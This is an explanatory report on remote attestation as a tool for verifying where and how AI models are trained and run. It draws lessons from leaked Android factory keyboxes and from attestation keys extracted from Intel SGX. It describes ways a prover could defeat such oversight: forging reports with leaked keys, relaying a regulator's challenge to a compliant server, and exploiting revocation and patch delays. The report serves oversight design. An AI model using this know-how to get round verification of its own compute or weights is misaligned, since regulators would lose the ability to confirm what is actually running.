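# What leaked attestation keys teach about verifying where and how AI runs

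## How remote attestation works and why AI oversight would rely on it

In remote attestation, a device uses a signed statement to prove facts about its hardware and software to a distant party. The distant party cannot inspect the machine directly, so it relies on a secret key held in the hardware and on the manufacturer's assurance that the key only signs true statements. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force and gives the example of a bank whose systems refuse to deal with a machine that is not in a known good state. The prover is the party whose computing is being examined, and the verifier is the party examining it. The signed statement is called the attestation report (Intel calls it a quote), and the secret key that signs it is called the attestation key.

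Under proposals for AI oversight, attestation would cover training runs, model weights and deployment, and the location of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI chips sign workload certificates, which record the code and data that produced a model, so that one state could check another's compliance with a treaty. The owner of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, could release the decryption key only to hardware with an acceptable attestation report, and a similar report could later show a regulator which model is in use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses attestation to tie safety test results to one exact model, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how an outside party could confirm that a given output came from a given model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes servers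 at known locations that time a chip's replies to cryptographic challenges. A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light.

Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own reports of how much computing power they use, with no independent technical check. A direct check would require developers to hand over weights and data, which they guard closely. Cryptographers can prove a computation correct without trusted hardware, but their methods still require too much computation for large models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites proving times of about a minute for a network with only 18 million weights. By contrast, running a model with 8 billion weights in the protected mode of an Nvidia chip adds less than 7% to the work. Attestation therefore needs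 much less computation than cryptographic proof, but the verifier has to trust the hardware.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that gives the same string. A measurement is the hash of the software loaded on a device.

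Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The owner keeps one secret and publishes the other. Anyone with the secret key can sign a message, and others can use the public key to check the signature but not to produce one.

The verifier still needs to know whose public key it is, so a certificate ties the key to an identity. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, compare certificates to identity cards. A certificate authority vouches that a name belongs to a public key, much as a government vouches that a name belongs to a face. In attestation, the authority is usually the manufacturer. Its most valuable key, the root key, is a target for thieves, so the manufacturer uses it rarely, to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys. The intermediate keys sign the certificates of individual devices. A verifier that knows the root's public key can follow this series of signatures, called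 the certificate chain, down to the device's own key.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

If the attestation key were stored in ordinary memory, the machine's owner could copy it and sign anything. Manufacturers therefore keep the key, and the code that uses it, where the operating system should not be able to reach them. They also offer similar protection for customers' software.

An enclave is a protected area of a processor that the machine's own operating system should not be able to read or alter. Many papers call it a trusted execution environment. Intel's first version for general software, SGX, requires programmers to split an application into a part that runs inside the enclave and a part that stays outside. A virtual machine is a complete simulated computer with its own operating system, and cloud providers run many of them on one server. A confidential virtual machine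 keeps its contents hidden from the provider's software, and programmers don't have to split an application to run it there. Ansari considers TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, more relevant to AI oversight than SGX because it could in principle hold a whole training job.

In *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, Christer and Rezabek trace how the Intel and AMD products make their attestation reports. Ansari describes how attestation works on Nvidia's H100, a type of graphics processor (GPU) used to train and run large AI models.

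| Product | What it protects | What signs the report |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | An enclave with part of one application | A special "quoting" enclave on the same machine |
| Intel TDX | A confidential virtual machine | A quoting enclave, which is itself an SGX enclave |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A confidential virtual machine | AMD's Secure Processor, with a key specific to the chip or to the cloud provider |
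| Nvidia H100 | Work on the GPU | The GPU, whose trust rests on keys fused in at manufacture |

Because TDX borrows its signer from SGX, a flaw that exposes SGX's attestation keys can undermine TDX reports too.

These products share a threat model, the list of attackers and attacks that a product is designed to resist. It mainly covers attackers who control the machine's software, such as a dishonest administrator. Allen and colleagues stress that it excludes attackers with physical access to the machine. A cloud customer who relies on a report therefore also relies on the provider to guard the building.

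### One exchange, check by check

Suppose an AI company has promised a regulator that a server called Larch-7 runs a published safety-testing program. The company is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. The regulator has built the program from its source code and computed the measurement it expects, 9F3A. (Real measurements run to 64 characters or more.) The exchange then goes like this:

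1. The regulator picks a fresh random number, 48213, and sends it to Larch-7. Cryptographers call a single-use number of this kind a nonce.
2. The hardware measures the software. On an SGX machine the processor hashes the protected code and data as they load and fixes the result when loading ends. Here it gets 9F3A.
3. The hardware puts 9F3A and 48213 into one message, with some details about its own state, and signs the message with the attestation key.
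4. The company sends the regulator this report and the certificate chain.
5. The regulator checks the number, the signature, the chain, the revocation list and the measurement. It accepts the report only if all of them pass.

Commercial products add intermediate steps. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the hardware on a TDX server first produces a local report. The quoting enclave then confirms that the report comes from the same machine before signing it for outsiders. Measurement can also happen in stages, with each stage measuring the next. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in permanent memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system before launching it.

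The random number rules out old reports. Say Larch-7 ran the testing program in March and has run something else since. The company may have kept the March report, which has the right measurement and a valid signature, but that report cannot contain 48213 because the regulator had not picked the number yet. However, the number shows only that the hardware signed the report recently, and the measurement inside may date from when the machine started up.

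Suppose Larch-7 is running an altered program with the measurement 41D0. The company could edit the outgoing report to read 9F3A, but the signature covers the original values, so it would no longer match the report.

The company could also skip the hardware, generate its own key pair and sign 9F3A and 48213 itself. The signature would be mathematically valid, but a verifier checking the certificate chain would detect the forgery because no certificate connects the company's key to the manufacturer's root.

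A revocation list is a published list of keys or certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. Suppose the manufacturer learned that somebody had copied the key in Larch-7. The signatures in its certificate chain would still be valid, so a verifier that checked only the chain would miss the problem. Costan and Devadas say that the lack of an obvious way to revoke a certificate is a major issue in certificate systems generally, and describe expiry dates as the first line of defence.

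Comparing measurements detects real hardware running the wrong software. An unedited report from the altered program contains the measurement 41D0 and passes every other check. As Costan and Devadas explain, an owner can load any software, but the verifier refuses to deal with software whose measurement it does not expect. Attestation would therefore stop the company from passing off the altered program as the published one, though not from running it.

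A matching measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program works well. If the published code has a bug, a program with the measurement 9F3A has the same bug. The measurement also does not cover files that the program reads later, unless the design includes them. This is a large gap for AI, because the same program can load many different models. *Attestable Audits* addresses this gap by tying each test result to separate hashes of the audit code, the audit data and the model weights.

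A report also has fields that a careless verifier might skip. As Intel puts it, "Trusting the quote is not the same as trusting the enclave". In a walkthrough for developers, Intel generates a sample quote, verifies it, and then finds from its contents that the enclave was running in debug mode. No live service should trust an enclave running in debug mode. A quote from a machine that lacks the latest security patches can also verify, with a warning, and Intel leaves the verifier to decide whether that is acceptable.

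### What a valid report proves

If every check passes, then strictly speaking, all the regulator knows about Larch-7 is that someone with access to the attestation key signed the values 9F3A and 48213 after the regulator chose the number.

The hardware signs the measurement *m* and the random number *n* with the secret half of the attestation key, *sk*, producing a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*, *n*). The regulator then uses the public half, *pk*, to confirm that Verify(*pk*, *m*, *n*, *s*) holds. Neither calculation includes the machine itself, so anyone who has *sk* could sign any *m* on a laptop in another country, and the signature would still pass the regulator's check.

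An attestation signing key can be public without anyone having stolen it. According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, phones that launched before Android 7.0 typically lack hardware attestation and produce the same sort of certificate in software, using a signing key that is in Android's source code. The signatures are valid but worthless as evidence about the phone, because an attacker could have used the same key to make them. Even on phones with proper hardware, a valid certificate chain to Google's root, with nothing in it revoked, shows only that a key is in "hardware that Google believes to be secure". The signature does not prove that the hardware is secure, though Google's belief may well be justified.

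*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) introduces remote attestation as a proof that a program is running as expected, which is how most people use the term. To conclude this from a valid signature, the regulator also has to assume that the manufacturer issued the key properly and has not revoked it, that the key stayed secret, and that it belongs to Larch-7.

Some manufacturers generate attestation keys outside the device and copy them in. Birkholz and colleagues point out that such a key must exist in unencrypted form at some stage, and that its protection can range from an enclave in the chip to locked doors around the factory. If a device generates its own key pair, the private key never has to leave it. The public key must still be sent for certification, and an attacker who substitutes their own public key on the way gets a genuine certificate for it.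 For Intel's larger server processors, the server submits a file describing them to Intel's registration service, which issues a certificate once it confirms they are genuine.

Remote attestation is trustworthy only if the manufacturer is honest. Allen and colleagues note that nothing in the protocol would prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid reports for a fake machine. A cloud customer may reasonably accept this risk, but rival governments checking a treaty could not. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the main obstacles to relying on AI chips for verification between the United States and China.

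The attestation key has to stay secret from everyone, including the machine's owner. It can leak without anyone opening the chip, through a side channel, which is a physical or timing trace that reveals the secrets a computation handles. Anyone who obtains one key can forge any number of reports.

This assumption is less safe in AI oversight than in the cloud business. Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud provider that loads exactly the software its customers specify, because customers who care about security will pay for nothing else. A regulated AI company, by contrast, may own the chips, keep them in its own building and stand to gain from a false report. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for a key that the prover cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence of tampering. Ansari judges that today's commercial attestation is still well short of a version that could withstand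 a state with physical possession of the chips, though the gap is narrowing.

A valid certificate chain shows that the key came from a genuine chip, but not which chip or which rack it is in. If the company keeps one compliant server for inspections and forwards the regulator's challenge number to it, that server will return an accurate report about itself. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between a report and the system it describes, so that nobody can present claims from a more trustworthy system as their own.

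Part of the answer is to attest a key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a shared secret over an open line. In the scheme Costan and Devadas describe, the program on the server produces its half of the exchange, and the hardware includes a hash of the exchanged messages in what it signs. The regulator then shares a secret with the measured program and can encrypt everything it sends afterwards. The regulator then knows which program it is talking to, but not whether that program runs on Larch-7. For that it needs a separate record that connects keys to machines. But some manufacturers protect privacy by installing a batch key, one attestation key shared by many devices, so that a report cannot identify any one of them.

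**Revocation.** The regulator checked the revocation list, but that check catches a leaked key only if the manufacturer has learned of the leak and decided to act on it. The verifier also needs a recent copy of the list. Intel tells operators to work from a stored copy of its lists and other verification data, and currently sets that copy to expire 30 days after download. A verifier that follows the rules can therefore keep accepting a key for weeks after Intel has revoked it.

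## Leaked factory keys in Android phones

Google has required new Android phones to support attestation since Android 8, and many attestation keys have leaked since then. A banking app's server, for example, can request an attestation report on a phone's operating system. The report shows whether the owner has unlocked the phone for modification, whether the phone started up with properly signed software, and how recent its security patches are. The person with a motive to falsify the report is often the phone's owner, who has physical possession of the device. An AI company under inspection is in a similar position.

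### From Google to the production line

At first, Google generated the attestation keys for Android phones and sent them to manufacturers to copy into the phones. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that, for Android 8 and later, manufacturers had to install a batch key from Google on each device during production. The keybox, the package containing the keys and their certificates, was often a file that the phone's secure hardware imported.

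Birkholz and colleagues' warning about keys made outside the device applies here. Copies of a batch key existed at Google, at the manufacturer and in every phone of the batch, and a thief needed only one of them. Google calls this system "operationally complex" in its white paper on digital identity, *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), and acknowledges that it created a risk that manufacturers would mismanage secret keys.

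### Why 100,000 phones shared a key

Google had a privacy reason for giving many phones the same key. Each report comes with the certificate of the key that signed it. If every phone had its own permanent key, a bank, a game and a shop could compare certificates and recognise the same phone, even if its owner used a different name with each. When 100,000 phones share a key, they can only use the certificate to narrow it down to one of those 100,000 phones.

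Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials*, part of the compatibility rules for Android 8, required manufacturers to share each attestation key among enough devices that nobody could use it to identify one of them. The rules suggested one way to comply, which was to use a single key for a model's first 100,000 units and then, optionally, a different key for each further 100,000. A model with a million units could therefore have ten keys.

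The drawback is that a single phone can expose the key of the whole batch. Suppose that each phone has an independent probability *p* of giving up its key. The probability that a key shared by *N* phones leaks is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in 100,000 and *N* is 100,000, this comes to about 63%. With separate keys, the same 100,000 phones would lose one key on average, and the thief could impersonate only one phone. (Real leaks aren't independent, since one flaw can affect a whole model, so the number is only an illustration.)

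Sharing a key across a batch of phones also makes a leak harder to deal with. A forged report has the same certificate as genuine reports from the rest of the batch. According to *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking attestation, revoking a shared key makes every legitimate phone that relies on it fail the check too.

### How the keys escaped

On a well-made phone, the keybox file is encrypted so that only that phone's secure hardware can open it, so a copy is useless on any other device. But engineers need to load test keys during development, so the software commonly has a test mode that accepts unencrypted ones. According to A-SIT Plus, keys can leak when a manufacturer or one of its suppliers uses unencrypted keyboxes outside controlled testing. Anyone who can read the phone's storage can then copy the file and use it on other devices.

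Google's certification rules forbid unencrypted keyboxes on phones for sale. But A-SIT Plus says that fully automated checks are generally impractical, so Google relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances. This weakens the certificate chain, since a bank that accepts a report because it leads to Google's root is also trusting the phone's manufacturer, and perhaps a supplier the bank has never heard of, to have followed the rules.

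Keys can also leak before they reach a phone. Barnes and Willden list accidental disclosure and mishandling among the reasons Google might have to revoke a key, alongside suspected extraction by an attacker. A sample revocation entry from Android Developers gives the reason as "Key stored on unsecure system".

Keys can also leak through flaws in the secure hardware. GrapheneOS, which makes an alternative version of Android, says the only practical way to bypass hardware attestation is to exploit this hardware and obtain signing keys. This seems too strong, because someone who copies an unencrypted keybox doesn't need to break the secure hardware. The claim is more plausible for phones whose manufacturers encrypted the keys properly. A-SIT Plus also rejects the opposite view, common in community write-ups, that every phone's factory key should count as leakable. None of these sources gives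 the number of keys leaked by each route.

### What a leaked keybox allows

A modified phone with a leaked keybox can pass as an untouched one. The revocation list was the only check the regulator ran on Larch-7 that could expose the forgery. The leaked key does not unlock anyone else's phone or decrypt the data on it.

The value of a leaked key therefore depends on how many services act on these reports. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) searched 125,421 Android apps for references to Google's two attestation services. About 90% referred to neither, and the proportion was almost the same for banking apps. Of the banking apps that did refer to one, about three quarters mentioned only the older service, which Google had fully shut down by January 2025. The search left out phone manufacturers' own attestation systems, such as Samsung's, so it may understate the use of attestation somewhat.

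A-SIT Plus concludes that leaked keyboxes have surprisingly little effect on security in most deployments. The main exception is a service that requires a valid report before granting access. An AI inspection scheme would usually be such a service.

Some people use leaked keyboxes on phones they have modified themselves, and may not want to defraud anyone. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, criticises an experimental Google feature that lets companies block people who run independent versions of Android, which many choose in order to block trackers and ads. GrapheneOS lists apps that ban its system, which it considers much more secure than the systems those apps accept. The owner of such a phone might want a leaked keybox just to open a banking app.

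Sources disagree about how useful leaked keys are to criminals. A-SIT Plus thinks they are poorly suited to mass malware campaigns, because attackers would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and extra infrastructure, while phishing is cheaper. The security vendor Licel claims in *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) that leaked keyboxes in circulation let attackers defeat the remote identity checks that companies run on new customers.

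Both may be right. Mass malware has to run on victims' phones, but fraudsters who open false accounts can use their own phones. A-SIT Plus itself says that leaked keys matter most when attackers control the device and can carefully manage how often they use the key. An AI company that wanted to deceive an inspector would meet both conditions, since it would own the servers and might need only a few false reports.

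### How long a leaked key lasts

Estimates of how long a leaked key stays usable come mainly from community reports and security vendors. Community reports cited by A-SIT Plus say a traded keybox commonly lasts "days to a couple of weeks" once it becomes visible at scale. Some sellers promise keys that last for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises scepticism and describes many of these offers as effectively scams, because Google has already revoked the key or will soon after the sale.

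Licel claims to detect maliciously used keyboxes two months earlier on average, which it presents as a head start on Google's revocations. Licel sells this early warning, so it has a commercial interest in the gap being long.

The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the community estimate starts when a key is in wide use and Licel's starts when Licel first notices the misuse. Neither can include leaked keys that nobody has noticed. Android Developers says that Google typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, but somebody who used a key rarely and never sold it might avoid discovery for much longer.

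### Remote Key Provisioning

Google's replacement for factory keys is called Remote Key Provisioning. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, gives two main reasons for it: to make phones recoverable after a compromise, and to tighten the supply chain for keys. Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, the design document, sets the goal that nobody outside the device's secure components should be responsible for managing private keys. It works as follows:

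1. The phone's secure hardware generates a key pair from a secret unique to that phone. The private half never leaves the hardware.
2. In the factory, the manufacturer reads out the public half and uploads it to Google.
3. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the secure hardware generates a supply of attestation keys. The phone sends their public halves to Google in a request signed with the private key from step 1.
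4. Google's server checks the request against the public key it has on file and returns certificates for the new attestation keys.
5. When an app asks for a report, the phone assigns one of these keys to that app.
6. The certificates soon expire, and the phone requests new ones.

A thief who copied the factory's records in step 2 would get only public keys, which cannot sign anything.

Bires expected certificates to last for up to two months, but Google now says they last 14 days. If Google learns that a phone is compromised, it can refuse to renew the phone's certificates, and the existing ones expire within two weeks even if a verifier never checks the revocation list. Google can also revoke the key of a single phone instead of a whole batch.

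The new system protects privacy without batch keys by giving each app a different attestation key, so that two apps cannot compare certificates to recognise a phone, and by changing the keys regularly. Android Open Source Project's *Android 15* (2024) accordingly rewords its rule to require that attestation keys not be usable as permanent device identifiers. Google could in principle still connect the keys to the phone that requested them. Bires says that Google prevents this by splitting the work between servers, so that the server that checks a phone's identity does not see the attestation keys. An owner's privacy therefore now depends on how Google runs its servers, whereas under the old system it came from sharing a key with 100,000 other phones.

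Google says that key leaks affect only the older system. This is a fair description of leaked keyboxes, but the secure hardware could still have flaws. An attacker who extracted a phone's private key could presumably request certificates in that phone's name until Google noticed, though the damage would be limited to one phone identity. The new system also does not by itself stop a modified phone from forwarding a request to an unmodified one.

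The design document also allows a different version of step 2. Instead of uploading each public key, a manufacturer can sign it with its own certifying key and store the certificate on the phone. The manufacturer then holds a valuable secret again, because anyone who stole the certifying key could vouch for phones that do not exist. Google therefore recommends the upload, and requires manufacturers that choose the other method to pass an audit of their factory's physical security, the systems that protect the certifying key, and their incident response plans.

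### The changeover and the phones left behind

The changeover has taken longer than Google planned. In 2022 Bires wrote that the new system would be mandatory from Android 13, but according to Android Developers it was still optional under Android 15. (A-SIT Plus says that Android 15 requires it, but Google's own account is the better authority on Google's rules.)

| Version or date | Change |
|---|---|
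| Android 8 | Manufacturers must install batch keys from Google |
| Android 12 | Remote Key Provisioning becomes available as an option |
| Android 14 | Google can update the provisioning software separately from the rest of the system |
| Android 16 | Phones that launch with this version support only Remote Key Provisioning |
| 1 February 2026 | A new Google root key begins to sign certificate chains |
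| 10 April 2026 | Phones with Remote Key Provisioning use only the new root |

The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Key Provisioning* describes the Android 14 change. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for organisations that check Android certificates, confirms that the April switch went ahead. Google also plans to add signatures to key attestation that should withstand quantum computers, and its *Security for the Quantum Era* includes Remote Key Provisioning in the same programme.

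Older phones with factory keys cannot replace them and still use the old root. The Android 16 rule applies only to phones that launch with that version, so a phone updated to Android 16 can still have its factory key. Phones that launched with Android 12 to 15 may have either system, depending on what the manufacturer chose.

The new root makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Since 10 April 2026, a current report from a phone with Remote Key Provisioning should lead to the new root, while a report signed with a factory key leads to the old one. A service could exclude leaked factory keys by rejecting the old root, but this would turn away every honest customer with an older phone. Google advises developers to trust both roots, but a service that does so remains exposed to any leaked factory key that Google has not yet revoked.

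GrapheneOS recommends another defence for these phones, which is to pair an app with a particular device. After the first contact, the app's server checks that later reports come from a key in the same phone's hardware, so an impostor can't use a key leaked from another phone. The first contact is still vulnerable to a leaked key, unless the verifier has another reason to trust the phone.

### Where secrets would exist in AI chip production

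Attackers could forge Android reports because of weaknesses in how manufacturers handled secret keys and how phones stored them. They didn't need to break a signature scheme or steal Google's root key. A company can make the same kind of mistake outside the factory. According to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026), a website breach exposed the key that Keystone used to authenticate its wallets, which are small devices that store cryptocurrency keys. Counterfeit wallets could then pass as genuine, so Keystone decided to destroy 18,835 wallets.

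Anyone who proposes to rely on attestation from AI chips should therefore ask which companies handle secret keys during production, and at what stage. The most important key is the chip's first secret, such as the one fused into Nvidia's H100 at manufacture. If the chip generates this key itself, the factory never needs to see it. If factory equipment generates the key and writes it into the chip, that equipment, its stored records and its operators all have to be trustworthy, as they did on the Android production lines.

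The next stage is registration, when somebody records that a public key belongs to a genuine chip. An AI chip may pass through several companies, including its designer, the factory that makes it, and the firms that assemble boards and servers. Google's design faces a similar problem with phones. In the design's last planned phase, the chip vendor registers or certifies the public key at its own facilities, in addition to the phone manufacturer's work in the factory. If AI chip manufacturers did the same before the chips left their control, the firms that assemble servers would not need to handle any secret keys.

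Test modes need similar attention. Engineers who develop AI chips presumably need test keys too, and a chip that still accepted those keys after sale could repeat the problem of the unencrypted keyboxes. Google found no practical way to rule out the problem with automated checks alone, so a regulator would probably have to examine samples of finished chips as well as the manufacturer's paperwork.

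AI chips are an easier case than phones in one respect, because there is little reason for them to share batch keys. A data centre chip has no private owner whose movements a permanent key would reveal, and a regulator usually wants to know which chip it is dealing with. Each chip could therefore have its own key, and a leak would compromise one chip instead of 100,000.

Older hardware is a harder problem. If AI chips, like the older phones, cannot replace their factory keys, chips sold before a treaty will still have those keys after it takes effect. A state might reasonably refuse to trust keys that a rival's manufacturers had handled years earlier.

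Even a system that kept every private key inside its chip would depend on an accurate list of public keys. A spy who copied the list couldn't use it to forge anything, but an insider who added one false entry could obtain genuine certificates for a chip that does not exist. A regulator could guard against this by comparing the number of entries with the number of chips the factory made, though it would need production records it could trust.

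## Attestation keys extracted from Intel SGX through software

Android's factory keys passed through several companies before they reached a phone, and any of those companies could leak them. Intel's SGX protects the attestation key with an enclave, but researchers have extracted attestation keys from genuine Intel processors several times using only software.

### One enclave signs for all the others

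On an SGX machine, the quoting enclave signs the reports of all the other enclaves. Intel wrote this enclave, as van Schaik, Seto and colleagues explain in *SoK*. The machine stores the attestation key encrypted on disk, and only the quoting enclave should be able to decrypt it.

This design is weak because the quoting enclave has the same protection as the enclaves whose reports it signs. A flaw that lets an attacker read enclave memory may expose the attestation key as well as the application's secrets. If Larch-7 were an SGX machine with such a flaw, the AI company could run the altered program, 41D0, and sign a report for 9F3A.

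### Group signatures and per-machine keys

Intel's original signing scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), used group signatures. Each machine in a group has its own private key, *sk*₁, *sk*₂ and so on, but the group shares one public key, *gpk*. When any machine in the group signs the measurement *m* and the random number *n*, the resulting signature *s* passes the check Verify(*gpk*, *m*, *n*, *s*) but doesn't show which machine made it. In EPID's most private mode, even Intel cannot tell whether two quotes came from the same machine. Verifiers sent each quote to Intel's attestation service to be checked.

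EPID protects privacy much as Android's batch keys did, but without giving every machine the same secret. That difference did little to help a verifier detect forgeries. In *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) point out that one leaked key could let any number of fake machines pass as genuine until Intel revoked it.

In the later scheme, each machine has its own certificate and signs with an ordinary digital signature. Intel's larger server processors have supported only this scheme since the third generation of Xeon Scalable chips. Intel says it made the change mainly because data centre customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. The verifier can now run its own checking service. Armin, a user on Intel's forum, noted that the change meant losing some privacy. A regulator would probably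 welcome that loss, because it might notice, for example, if one machine's key started signing reports from two places.

### Three breaks between 2018 and 2022

Two teams independently discovered the Foreshadow attack and reported it to Intel in January 2018. Modern processors save time by executing instructions before they finish checking whether those instructions are allowed. They discard the results if the check fails, but the discarded work can leave timing traces, which Foreshadow used as a side channel to read enclave memory.

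In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave and forged reports with them. Intel's attestation service approved the forgeries. The researchers could convince a remote party that code they controlled outside SGX was running in a genuine enclave. A user who trusted such a report might send the attacker the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and the owner of a model's weights might send the key that decrypts them.

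The basic attack did not require administrator rights or a mistake in the enclave's code. The flaw was in the processor, so even Intel's own enclaves were vulnerable, although specialists had written them and nobody had found obvious security flaws in them. Installing every available update would not have helped, since Intel had not yet written a patch.

Intel found that related flaws could also expose data from other customers' virtual machines on a shared server. The fixes included operating system updates and new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that Intel can change after sale. For full protection, SGX users also had to turn off hyper-threading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once. Intel's attestation results include a warning if hyper-threading is on.

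**SGAxe.** By 2020, Intel had released several rounds of microcode updates and new processor designs to protect SGX from side channels. That June, The Hacker News (2020) reported that SGAxe had recovered SGX's cryptographic keys from a fully updated machine that Intel's attestation server trusted. SGAxe built on an earlier attack called CacheOut. According to van Schaik and colleagues, Intel released its fix for the underlying flaw three months after first acknowledging it. During those months, an operator could install every update and still have a vulnerable machine. Intel had to issue the new microcode for five processor families, the oldest from 2015.

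In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022) extracted SGX attestation keys within a few seconds. The attack needed administrator rights, so it posed little risk to most computer users, but SGX is supposed to protect enclaves even from administrators. The processor directly returned leftover data that it should have withheld, rather than leaking it through a side channel, so the defences against earlier attacks did not help.

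ÆPIC Leak affected most of Intel's 10th, 11th and 12th generation processors. Some of these processors were immune to Foreshadow and CacheOut, while many older ones were immune to ÆPIC Leak, so replacing old hardware exchanged one set of flaws for another. Intel released new microcode and updated its SGX software development kit. In the short term, Borrello and colleagues saw no option but to disable the affected feature or stop relying on SGX.

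Van Schaik and colleagues showed what this could mean for a live service. Two months after ÆPIC Leak became public, Intel's service still gave vulnerable machines its best status, "trusted". The researchers bought a server and joined Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep transactions private. Every participating machine's enclave held a copy of one master key. The researchers extracted this key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began, and also the server's attestation key. (They decrypted only their own transactions.)

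The SGX.Fail website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, describes a line of vulnerable PCs that were cheap, widely available and able to pass Secret Network's checks. The network stopped registering machines three days after the researchers confirmed the problem, and later replaced the master key. The new key protects later transactions, but anyone who had already taken the old key can still read earlier transactions.

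### TCB recovery, from patch to rejection

Intel expected to have to repair SGX after sale. Anati, an Intel engineer, described the process in a 2016 talk, *TEE*, and introduced it with the words "In the unlikely event of a security vulnerability". Intel calls the process TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for SGX to be secure. For a flaw in the processor, it works roughly as follows:

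1. Intel writes new microcode with a higher security version number, say 8 instead of 7.
2. The computer maker puts the microcode into an update for the BIOS, the software that starts the machine.
3. The machine's operator installs the update and restarts.
4. The processor derives new keys from its built-in secret and the new version number, and Intel registers or certifies the machine again.
5. Intel publishes status data that marks version 7 as out of date.
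6. The verifier obtains the new data and decides whether to reject machines that still have version 7.

A machine with version 8 can derive the keys for version 7, so it can still read its old files. A machine with version 7 cannot derive the keys for version 8, so an attacker can't use an unpatched machine to obtain them. This limit doesn't invalidate signatures made with a stolen version 7 key, so recovery also depends on steps 5 and 6.

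This involves the computer maker because, on machines that used group signatures, the processor derived its keys before the operating system loaded. Microcode loaded later by the operating system could fix the flaw but not raise the version number. Computer makers test BIOS updates carefully because a bad one can damage the motherboard. Van Schaik and colleagues examined updates from six manufacturers for six SGX flaws, and the median manufacturer had a median delay of 52 days after disclosure. HP's median was 25 days and Lenovo's was 125. These figures understate the delays because they exclude products that never received a fix. By contrast, an earlier study that the researchers cite found that 78.8% of software vulnerabilities had a fix by the day they became public.

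Operators then add delay at step 3, because they often have to install BIOS updates by hand. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, operators of some newer machines can avoid part of this delay by installing certain fixes through the operating system and having attestation reflect them. Other fixes still need a new BIOS.

The delay at step 5 is deliberate. Intel explains that marking machines out of date immediately could deny service to a large share of a verifier's users, so it allows a grace period. For ÆPIC Leak, the dates were:

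| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers report the flaw to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops registering machines |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel begins to enforce the fix through attestation |
| January 2023 | Enforcement reaches popular servers and desktops |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for enforcement |

For at least 112 days, Intel's service could accept machines as trustworthy even though their flaw and the code to attack it were public. Intel brought the date forward only after van Schaik and colleagues reported their results.

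Intel also delayed enforcement of an earlier batch of fixes from 19 July 2022 to a date that could be as late as 18 April 2023. A moderator on Intel's forum, Sahira_Intel, attributed the delay to partner feedback and technical problems with some products in the post *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date*.

Under the per-machine scheme, a verifier can choose to get new status data on the day Intel discloses a flaw. By default, it gets the data 12 months later. For the recovery Intel announced on 10 February 2026, the default data changes on 10 February 2027.

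The grace period has grown. In *Act now*, Beekman (2025), of the security company Fortanix, says that the valid versions of Intel's status data used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel extended this to six months for a recovery in March 2024 and to 12 months for another in November 2024. Verifiers had no reliable way to tell an old version from a new one, so a cloud provider could hide a missing patch for up to a year by presenting old data. Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing signed numbers that identify the latest versions. Fortanix sells products that check these numbers, but the problem was real, and it remains for any verifier that doesn't check them.

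### Why verifiers accept machines marked out of date

A verifier may accept a machine even after Intel marks it out of date. PowerDVD, CyberLink's program for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, used SGX to protect the discs' decryption keys. It accepted out-of-date machines because the SGX requirement already excluded many computers, and CyberLink would have lost more customers by requiring BIOS updates. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from a PC still vulnerable to Foreshadow and used it to impersonate a genuine enclave, and CyberLink's service sent them the disc keys.

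Intel's results can also be hard to interpret. A fully patched machine may still get a warning because of its settings, or because a flaw requires changes to the enclave's own code. Intel's status data doesn't show whether the enclave's developer has made those changes, so the verifier has to find out another way. The data can also be wrong. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel, another forum moderator, admitted that Intel had required a BIOS update for some machines in 2025 when an operating system update should have been enough. The mistake lasted from mid-May until at least August. A verifier that sees many warnings about trustworthy, well-maintained machines may reasonably start to allow exceptions.

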